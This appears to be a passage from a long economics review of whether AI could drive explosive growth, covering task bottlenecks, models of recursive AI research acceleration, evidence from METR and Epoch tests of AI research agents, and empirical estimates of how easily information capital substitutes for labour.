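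Bayesian Investor objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many kinds of tasks had much effect on production. Their examples of work likely to stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

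At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 109 years from 2023 for the share of tasks that people do to fall from 19 percent to 3 percent. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would take 44 years. Reaching 3 percent by 2030 would require a rate of about 26 percent a year, some 15 times the historical rate.

Jones replies that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and politics can also be weak links if they are slow to adapt.

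These examples are better evidence about adoption than about ability. An AI that learns to drive, cook and repair pipes by the same method need not spend two decades on each, so the slow development of single-purpose systems may be a poor guide to how fast it will progress. But a machine that can do a job in 2030 still has to become cheap, and manufacturers have to build it in large numbers. Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 allows a decade for that. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model and thinks a later date for human-level general-purpose robots explains nearly all of the difference from Jones's growth rates.

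Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, besides machines and people, that the economy can accumulate through investment. This alone changes little. The work of the inputs to each task is added together, so a digital worker that can do a task has much the same effect as a better machine for it. Digital workers would greatly speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that machines cannot do now, so their effect again depends on the pace of automation.

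### Working around a weak link

Businesses can redesign work so that a difficult task is no longer needed, instead of waiting for a machine that does it the way a person does. An online shop, for example, needs no cashiers. In a model where σ between tasks is below 1, eliminating a task has the same effect as a machine that does it in unlimited quantity at no cost. Jones and Tonetti allow for some redesign by letting new procedures replace old ones within a task, as when a tractor with satellite navigation replaced an ox and a plough, but they keep the list of tasks fixed.

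Coey argues that innovators would also target the bottlenecks, because they could profit most there. In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks at once, so nobody can concentrate research on the tasks that hold back output.

*Data-Driven Automation* gives this argument a mechanism by modeling machines that improve by learning from the data they generate at work. If tasks are complements, the tasks with the least data limit output at any given moment, so the economy puts more of its capital into them. Machines then learn those tasks, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are close enough substitutes, capital can concentrate in the tasks that machines already do well, and automation may stop at a small group of them.

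The main reply to Coey is that firms have always had this incentive to replace expensive labour, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The tasks that people still do are the ones that were hardest to automate. Directed research would therefore speed up automation only if it became more effective than in the past, for example because AI did much of it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own fast scenario, even if the last human tasks never quite disappear.

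AI could also help people do the remaining tasks instead of replacing them. Jones and Tonetti leave this out, because in their model people do a task either entirely or not at all. Coey thinks joint work is closer to how people use AI for some tasks. Such help matters most if some tasks stay human permanently, because growth then settles at the rate people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5 percent a year, partly by introspection. If AI tools raised it to 2 percent, weak links would eventually hold growth to about its present rate, instead of a quarter of it.

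### Work that people want other people to do

People may keep doing some work because customers prefer it that way. Jones suggests that a richer society may choose to value experiences that involve people, such as music, art and sport. If people treat these services as complements to everything else, the Baumol effect would slow measured growth even if machines could do every other job.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is strong enough to matter in essential work. He asks who would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best available diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. In his view, enough computing power can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so a human touch makes work more expensive to automate,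 but not impossible.

The argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker where the human performer is part of what customers buy. A robot that outruns every athlete does not give spectators more of what they come to a race to see. Restrepo treats live performance as likely supplementary work, which people could keep doing without holding back growth. But if an extra hour of it became ever more valuable as society got richer, and no machine could supply it, performance would be a bottleneck of the kind his assumptions rule out.

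In Baumol's account, fast-improving industries compete for workers, which raises performers' pay and the price of performances. Once machines do all bottleneck work, those industries no longer bid for performers, so demand would have to do more to raise the price. Restrepo finds that a worker's pay is then at most the value of the computing power that could replace them. That cap stops rising, so labour's share of income goes to zero, although total wages are still higher than before AI if computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs.

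Before that point, pay can rise even in jobs where AI does most of the tasks. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster scan reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones argues that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as self-driving cars would for Uber drivers.

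Restrepo finds that how abruptly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over a worker's last task only when wages have risen to the cost of replacing the worker, so pay levels off without a sudden drop. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, pay includes a premium for scarce skill, which disappears as soon as the algorithm becomes available.

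## Whether information processing can speed up research by itself

How soon machines take over the remaining human tasks depends largely on research, because the algorithms and robots they need still have to be invented. Research also seems to be the activity that information processing can speed up most, because its product is information, such as a drug formula, a chip design or a better way to train an AI system. Every factory can use the same idea at once, and a good idea can make workers, machines and energy more productive as well as computers. If computers could do research, cheap information would help produce more information and ease the limits set by other inputs.

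Nordhaus's growth model leaves this feedback out, though it is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Such a loop leads to lasting acceleration only if it overcomes the forces that slow research down. Economists usually describe those forces with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995.

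### The idea equation

Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. Then

yearly improvement in A = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

θ is a constant. λ, which is at most 1, measures the returns to parallel work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and spend more time coordinating. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θ·R^λ·A^(−β), so if β is 1, the same research effort produces half as much growth once technology has doubled.

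Each time A doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep growth steady. Jones and Tonetti assume that this factor is eight, so β/λ is 3 and its inverse, the return to research (λ/β), is a third. For AI software, A usually means efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the return to AI software research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

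Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does all the research. A fixed stock of computers, C, can run a number of automated researchers proportional to C·A, since doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many. Putting C·A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. If β is 0.9, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes six and a half years. So full automation of research does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965.

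Ord has two reservations about the explosive case. First, in the equation, progress is a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. If yearly improvement instead equals A·log(A), the growth rate itself grows exponentially, much as it does in Nordhaus's model, but A never becomes infinite. Second, the equation leaves out the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. If every new AI system takes at least three months to build and test, at most four generations fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord expects very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

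### When research also needs experiments

Automated researchers might propose thousands of ways to train a model, but testing them takes computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore model research effort as a CES function of two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. They work out the conditions under which AI progress would explode if computing power stayed fixed.

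| σ between researchers and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)·λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling even with unlimited automated researchers. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could already cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

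The formula for the ceiling on output also applies to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour has a similar share in research and σ is 0.5, unlimited free researchers would raise research effort by 50 percent. Progress would speed up once, by at most 50 percent, and then slow again as ideas got harder to find.

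To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. If companies minimise costs, they should use more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly they respond. Headcounts came from a business database, computing prices from rental rates for AI chips, and wages from financial statements and job advertisements.

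In the baseline calculation, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. The second calculation replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

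Both results can come from the same data because AI models grew so quickly. Suppose a company's staff grows tenfold while its research computing power and the size of its largest model both grow a thousandfold, and computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Computing power per employee has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, which implies a σ of 2. But an experiment at full size now takes a thousand times as much computing power, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. The company can run only as many of these experiments as before, so the number per employee has fallen tenfold in response to a hundredfold rise in their relative price, which implies a σ of 0.5.

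The two estimates differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, cheap chips save them work. If they can only judge an improvement at full size, each generation of models makes research more expensive.

The second estimate is also weak because Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing power and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so once the regression controls for training, only headcount can still vary with prices. The near-zero σ therefore shows only that companies using a given amount of computing power for training did not adjust their staff to the price of computing. The one-third figure is itself in doubt. It comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but according to a later estimate that Cunningham and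 colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The estimates don't depend on the level of the ratio, but a change in it over time would affect them.

Better judgement could relax the limit even if only full-size results matter. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from an experiment a thousandth as large, the same computers can test a thousand times as many methods. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, in effect assuming that AI will be no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. Computing power is also growing, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year according to Cunningham and colleagues. Even with a low σ, the ceiling on research would therefore keep rising, though only as fast as companies could build and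 power the chips.

Data can also limit AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering gives a one-time gain. The exercises used later in training may be easier to produce in quantity, and AI systems could help design them.

### Automation that never quite finishes

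The equation for fully automated research leaves out the period in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models that period with complementary tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did for the whole economy. AI progress feeds back into research in two ways. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, and greater efficiency lets the same computers do more automated research.

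Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability in computers is enough by itself to keep research accelerating. Efficiency gains alone make automated work abundant, but the tasks people still do then limit progress. If computers only become able to do more kinds of tasks, the same computers have to cover all of them, and the supply of automated research stops growing.

Shrinking the human share loosens the limit more than one might expect. When automated work is abundant, the most research that L people can support is

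ceiling = L·(human share of tasks)^(−1/(1−σ))

In Tadepalli's calibration, σ between research tasks is 0.61, so halving the share of tasks that people do raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The ceiling doubles because people concentrate on half as many tasks, and it rises about another threefold because fewer scarce tasks hold back the abundant ones. An explosion is therefore possible even while people still do a small and shrinking part of the research.

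Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the human share by μ percent. An explosion then requires both

λ·η/β > 1 and λ·μ/[(1 − σ)·β] > 1

To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail, which means that each doubling removes the same fraction of the tasks that people still do.

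The capability return is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent. By the formula, lowering σ to 0.3 and keeping the other estimates the same would still give a capability return of about 1.9. So in this model the outcome depends less on σ than on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate span a tenfold range. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

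Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers, not the computing power for experiments. The 49 percent probability therefore applies only if experiments are not a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the true probability is much lower.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues multiply together how strongly each step in a feedback loop responds to the step before it, instead of modelling each input. More research effort makes AI more efficient, greater efficiency makes it more capable, and a more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1 percent improvement in efficiency leads, after one pass around the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1 percent.

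They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, raising it by roughly 15 percent per point.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. Meeting the condition would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

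However, the comparison depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also list a tenfold estimate. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the return would be about 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

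Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate for years, but even eliminating its computation entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with finding new designs for models.

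### Links between fields of research

Research on chips can make up for slow progress in software, and vice versa. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network in which discoveries in one field speed up others. The model also includes feedback through the economy, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

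Progress in two fields can accelerate when they speed up each other's research, even if neither field could accelerate alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because each improvement speeds up further research in that field by less than 1 percent. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates. With more fields, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how much the network as a whole amplifies an improvement.

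In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of research in other fields. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads quickly enough, which is consistent with Tadepalli's result for a shrinking human share. Both results assume a speed of automation, so neither is evidence that AI will master the remaining tasks that quickly.

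Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop would sustain acceleration, assuming that AI can do the research: about 50 percent for software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for producing more chips. It makes sense that producing more chips has the highest odds, because that loop can work by accumulation alone, even if ideas run short. It is also the slowest loop, because it requires building factories and power plants, physical inputs that software alone would avoid.

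### Mathematics and the laboratory

If physical inputs limit research, fields that need few of them should speed up first. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof takes only thought and some computing power, and a computer can check the result at low cost. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Progress this fast shows how far AI can replace human thought when research needs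 little else. But it adds little to output directly, because the lack of a theorem holds back few industries.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to continue. They distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms and other things that are easy to check, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities can accelerate by themselves, because the better algorithms they produce improve these abilities in turn, with no other input needed. Mathematics, software and parts of computational chemistry could then advance quickly while messier fields moved slowly.

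Laboratory science needs instruments, materials, living cells and time. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. Backlogs would be expected to grow if ideas and experiments are complements and AI has made only ideas easier to produce. AI can still help discovery while the backlog grows, because a laboratory that can test only a hundred of its ideas gains if AI helps it choose better ones.

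AI can sometimes replace the experiment too. Finding a protein's shape used to take long laboratory work, but the AI system AlphaFold2 now predicts many shapes by computation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hill and Stein which found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures then increased relative to research on other proteins. The elasticity of substitution between computing and laboratory work was high for this one step of research, but later steps still needed laboratories.

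Evidence from other fields suggests that human expertise also remains a complement. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reviews studies which find that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and at companies that know the field well enough to filter out false leads. In the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. The difference in publications probably overstates the effect of AI, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The narrowing may reflect a pull towards subjects with plenty of data.

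More papers also need not mean more progress. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields. These combinations are riskier and more valuable than others. But AI also helps competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, the shorter profit period can outweigh the easier combining, and companies turn to small, safe improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because inventions arrive more often, but its growth can slow if the inventions become minor enough.

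### AI research so far

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science because it requires experiments, but they run on computers. The most direct evidence on whether it is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause this, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

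Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and that the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

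If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, extra cognitive work would hardly have sped up progress. METR's estimate therefore counts against a σ near zero, at least for the gains so far. It isn't decisive, because Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and AI may have helped them get more out of each experiment. It also doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because the computing power used for training kept growing throughout, though no faster than before.

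Anthropic as a company has sped up much less than its employees feel they have. In informal polls, staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, though METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain is close to what Cunningham and colleagues' condition would have required for a 16-point rise in the index, but the internal models score higher than that, so the condition now requires a larger gain.

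Measures of code have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a METR researcher, explains why this need not mean eight times as much research. If coding took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then no increase in coding speed could more than double output. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. METR (2026), a survey of how people use AI at work, distinguishes speed from value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly, and those tasks tend to be worth less.

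AI performs much worse when it has to do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

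Computing power was not the main obstacle in a similar test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but gave up on them after trying low-quality or artificial data. When criticized, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging and may have preferred their own approach.

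These results fit METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. People still choose what to pursue and when to abandon it, and AI makes the work in between much faster. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly the human share is shrinking comes from tasks of known length, which usually have a clear end point. If AI's judgement about open-ended questions improves more slowly than its performance on those tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, and capability could replace efficiency as the weaker part of the loop.

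## What measurements say about the elasticity

The models described so far use values of σ between 0.3 and 1.25, and most of those values are assumptions. Economists have tried to measure σ between capital and labour since the 1960s and still disagree about whether it is above or below 1. Few have measured it for information capital, the input that matters most here, and their results conflict.

### Why σ is hard to measure

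Technology makes workers and machines more effective at different rates, and no statistic measures those rates. Economists therefore cannot use the share rule to calculate σ just by comparing the growth of capital per worker with the change in capital's share of income relative to labour's. That method would work if technology never favoured one input over another.

The same recorded quantities and shares can imply that capital and labour are substitutes or complements, depending on how technology is assumed to change. Suppose capital per worker grows 2 percent a year and the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises 0.15 percent a year. If technology raises the effectiveness of both inputs equally, (σ − 1)/σ is 0.15/2, or 0.075, so σ is about 1.08 and the inputs are substitutes. If workers' effectiveness instead grows 2.3 percentage points a year faster than machines', effective capital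 per effective worker falls 0.3 percent a year. For capital's share to rise anyway, (σ − 1)/σ must be −0.5, so σ is about 0.67 and the inputs are complements.

Nordhaus gets almost exactly this pair of answers from American business data. The estimates below are from the 2017 revision, and those in the second column allow for technology that favours one input at a steady rate.

| Period | σ without a technology trend | σ with a technology trend |
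|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Allowing for errors that persist from one year to the next changes the figures for the whole period to 1.12 and 0.75, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from 1. Nordhaus concludes that the data provide little, if any, evidence on this question.

The technology trend may itself be partly automation. Jones and Tonetti fit a CES function to American business since 1950 and find that capital became 1 percent less productive each year while labour became 2.3 percent more productive. Taken literally, this means machines got worse throughout the computer age. They explain that automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labour on fewer. If they are right, including a trend in the regression removes the steady part of automation, and the resulting σ of 0.66 is too low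 for judging what cheap machines can eventually do. The regression without a trend errs in the other direction, because it attributes every change in shares to substitution, whatever the cause. The σ that matters for long-run growth could lie anywhere between the two.

### Estimates for all capital

Many economists compare places with different prices instead of relying on one country's history. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) did this across countries. Labour's share of income fell about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, while capital goods got cheaper. An input that gets cheaper gains share only if σ is above 1, and Nordhaus reports their estimate of σ as about 1.25.

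Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, notes that Glover and Short (2020) used similar data and found σ below 1 once they accounted for variables that the earlier study had left out. Growing market concentration and import competition in those years could explain the fall in labour's share instead.

Estimating σ from data on individual factories avoids the problem of technology trends, because the method needs no assumption about how technology evolves (Oberfield and Raval 2014). The later version of that paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval 2020), uses data on American manufacturing plants at a single point in time and estimates that σ for the whole sector is between 0.5 and 0.7.

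The elasticity of substitution is higher for a whole sector than for a typical plant because customers also move between plants. Suppose two plants are the same size, and capital makes up 20 percent of costs at one and 40 percent at the other. If wages rise 1 percent, costs rise 0.8 percent at the first plant but only 0.6 percent at the second, so the second gains customers. With a σ of 0.5 inside each plant and a price elasticity of demand of 4, σ for the two plants together is about 0.67. An economy can likewise shift towards information capital through the growth of firms that already use a lot of it, even if no single firm can easily replace workers.

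Two more results put σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Young (2025), who modelled capital, labour and purchased materials in American industries and found a σ between capital and labour of 0.4 to 0.5. They also cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), whose meta-analysis covered 121 studies, according to Jerbashian. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean σ of about 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and other problems. Publication bias raises the average because researchers who get a negative σ by chance tend to discard it, since it makes no economic sense, while estimates that are equally far off on the high side look plausible and are published.

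On balance, this evidence puts σ for all capital below 1. But most capital has little to do with information. In the nine European countries that Jerbashian studied, computers and communications equipment made up about 1 percent of the value of the capital stock, and software and other intellectual property about 4 percent. The other 95 percent was buildings, vehicles and ordinary machines, so σ for all capital mainly measures how well those replace people.

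### Estimates for information capital

Dewan and Min (1997), in *The substitution of information technology for other factors of production*, made an early attempt to measure σ for information capital, using a yearly survey of large American firms' spending on information technology (IT) between 1988 and 1992. They found that IT capital was a net substitute for both labour and ordinary capital, and predicted that its share of costs would grow. Firms use more of a net substitute when the other input gets more expensive, which can happen even if σ is well below 1, but the predicted growth in IT's cost share requires a σ above 1. Nordhaus reports that their estimate was slightly above 1, but too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

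Such estimates are fragile because information capital is a small part of costs. The common Allen definition of σ for three or more inputs divides the response of labour demand to computer prices by computers' share of costs. If that share is 2 percent and a 10 percent fall in computer prices reduces labour demand by 0.2 percent, σ is 1. If labour demand falls by 0.1 percent instead, σ is 0.5, and if it falls by 0.3 percent, σ is 1.5. Few datasets are precise enough to show such small differences in employment. In *Information Technology Substitution Revisited*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead recommend the Morishima definition, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes. Its value can depend on whether wages or computer prices change. Estimates that use different definitions are therefore only roughly comparable.

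Nordhaus took a simpler approach and compared the change in each asset's share of the American capital stock with the change in its relative price.

| Asset | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communications equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

For information-processing equipment, σ is 1.57 over the whole period from 1929 to 2015. These figures measure substitution between one kind of capital and all other fixed capital, and leave out labour. They also attribute every change in an asset's share to its price. When a price hardly changes, the result can be absurd, such as a σ of 387 for research and development in the 1990s. The high early values for computers and software probably reflect businesses buying them for the first time. The decline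 since then could mean that σ has fallen, or only that the first wave of adoption has ended.

Firm-level data allow a better test. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024) uses more than 300,000 yearly observations of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Software costs about the same everywhere in France but wages vary by place, so software is cheap relative to labour where wages are high. Technology could itself raise wages, so the study uses a source of wage differences that local firms do not control. When an industry grows nationally, the areas that specialise in it need more workers, and wages there rise for every employer.

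The estimates of σ between IT and other inputs are 0.28 for all industries and 0.13 for manufacturing. None of the estimates for 22 individual industries is above 1. The exact values are less certain than their small standard errors suggest. The 2019 working paper had 0.39 and 0.48, and a simpler calculation using the wage differences alone gives 0.57, which is still two and a half standard errors below 1.

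The French study also found that larger firms use more IT per worker, apparently because it helps them coordinate. When IT gets cheaper, these firms benefit most and take customers from smaller ones. They also pay a smaller share of their income as wages. Between 1995 and 2007, changes within groups of similar firms raised labour's share of income in France by 1.3 percentage points, while the movement of business between groups lowered it by 1.0. Labour's share therefore barely changed across the whole economy, and an economist who saw only economy-wide data might conclude that σ was close to 1.

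Korean data give a different result for software. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) estimated σ at 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. The estimates in a 2022 draft were similar, at 0.5 and 1.7. They attribute two thirds of the fall in labour's share in Korea between 1990 and 2018 to software. Substitution and rising markups, the gap between prices and costs, contributed equally to software's effect.

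Jerbashian's European estimates, for 1996 to 2020, are closer to the Korean ones. They combine information and communication technology (ICT) with intellectual property (IP), which includes software, research and development and organisational know-how. σ is above 1 between labour and this combined capital, but below 1 between labour and traditional capital. The published paper, Jerbashian (2026), reaches the same conclusion. For the United States, Jerbashian (2022) attributes about 80 percent of the fall in labour's share to ICT and IP capital. According to Jerbashian, Eden and Gaggl treated ICT equipment and software as one input and also attributed labour's falling share to it, arguing that it easily replaces routine work.

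The share rule provides a rough check on the European result. The combined income share of ICT and IP capital rose from 4.8 to 5.9 percent while labour's fell from 67.9 to 66.3 percent, and the quantity of ICT and IP capital grew about 2.4-fold. If labour stayed constant and technology favoured neither input, σ would be about 1.4. This estimate has the same identification problem, because firms may have moved towards research and software for reasons unrelated to price. It also depends on accounting, because national accounts treat software and research as investment, which adds to capital's income. Jerbashian notes that the shares of capital and labour would have stayed constant without the growth in income from IP.

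The choice of model can change the estimated elasticity even with the same data. When Jerbashian treats all capital as a single input, σ between capital and labour is below 1, but when the model separates the types of capital, it implies a σ above 1 for capital as a whole.

The French study has the most convincing source of price differences, but its data end in 2007 and its main model does not estimate a separate σ for software. The Korean study does estimate one and covers more recent years. All three studies suggest that hardware alone does not easily replace people. The French and Korean estimates that include hardware are below 1, and the high European σ is for a mixture that is mostly intellectual property. It remains unsettled whether software replaces people easily.

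The disagreement matters a great deal for long-run growth. If information capital earns 3 percent of income and σ is 0.28, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited amounts of it would raise output by only about 1.2 percent. If σ is 1.6, there is no ceiling. Even then, how long software would take to go from 2 percent of income to 80 percent depends on how fast it improves. Its effective quantity would have to double about 20 times relative to other inputs. That would take four centuries at 3.4 percent a year, the rate at which European IP capital has grown, but 33 years at 53 percent a year, the rate at which computing per dollar has grown.

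### The shrinking income share of computers

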